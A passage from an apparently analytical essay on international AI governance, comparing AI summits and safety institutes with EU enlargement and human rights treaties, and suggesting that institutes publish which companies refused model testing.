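| AI summits | Small and divided | Institutes that can test but not compel | Roughly yearly, but each host starts again | Few binding laws |

A government does not need all three. No European government risked losing an election over enlargement, but the Commission and repeated summits were enough. Human rights treaties have helped in some countries despite weak monitoring, because lawyers and activists used them at home.

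AI safety has few people so far who could sue as a tortured prisoner can, because nobody has yet been the victim of an AI catastrophe. Groups one might expect to support regulation can also oppose it. Chile endorsed the Seoul statement and drafted a bill with mandatory evaluations. According to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted, academics, companies and civil society all spoke against the government's revised text at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed the bill.

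Monitoring could improve fastest because the institutes already exist. A government could require its institute to publish which models it asked to test, which companies refused and what it found. This would not need a new treaty or US consent, and journalists and legislators could use the published information to hold ministers to account.

The summits are also held often enough to embarrass a government, but each host writes a new text and can leave out the previous summit's promises. EU leaders found it harder to drop the goal they had declared in Copenhagen, because it was still on the agenda when they met again. If delegates in Geneva in June 2027 began by asking which governments had set the thresholds they discussed in Seoul, the 27 countries behind the Seoul statement would at least have to answer.
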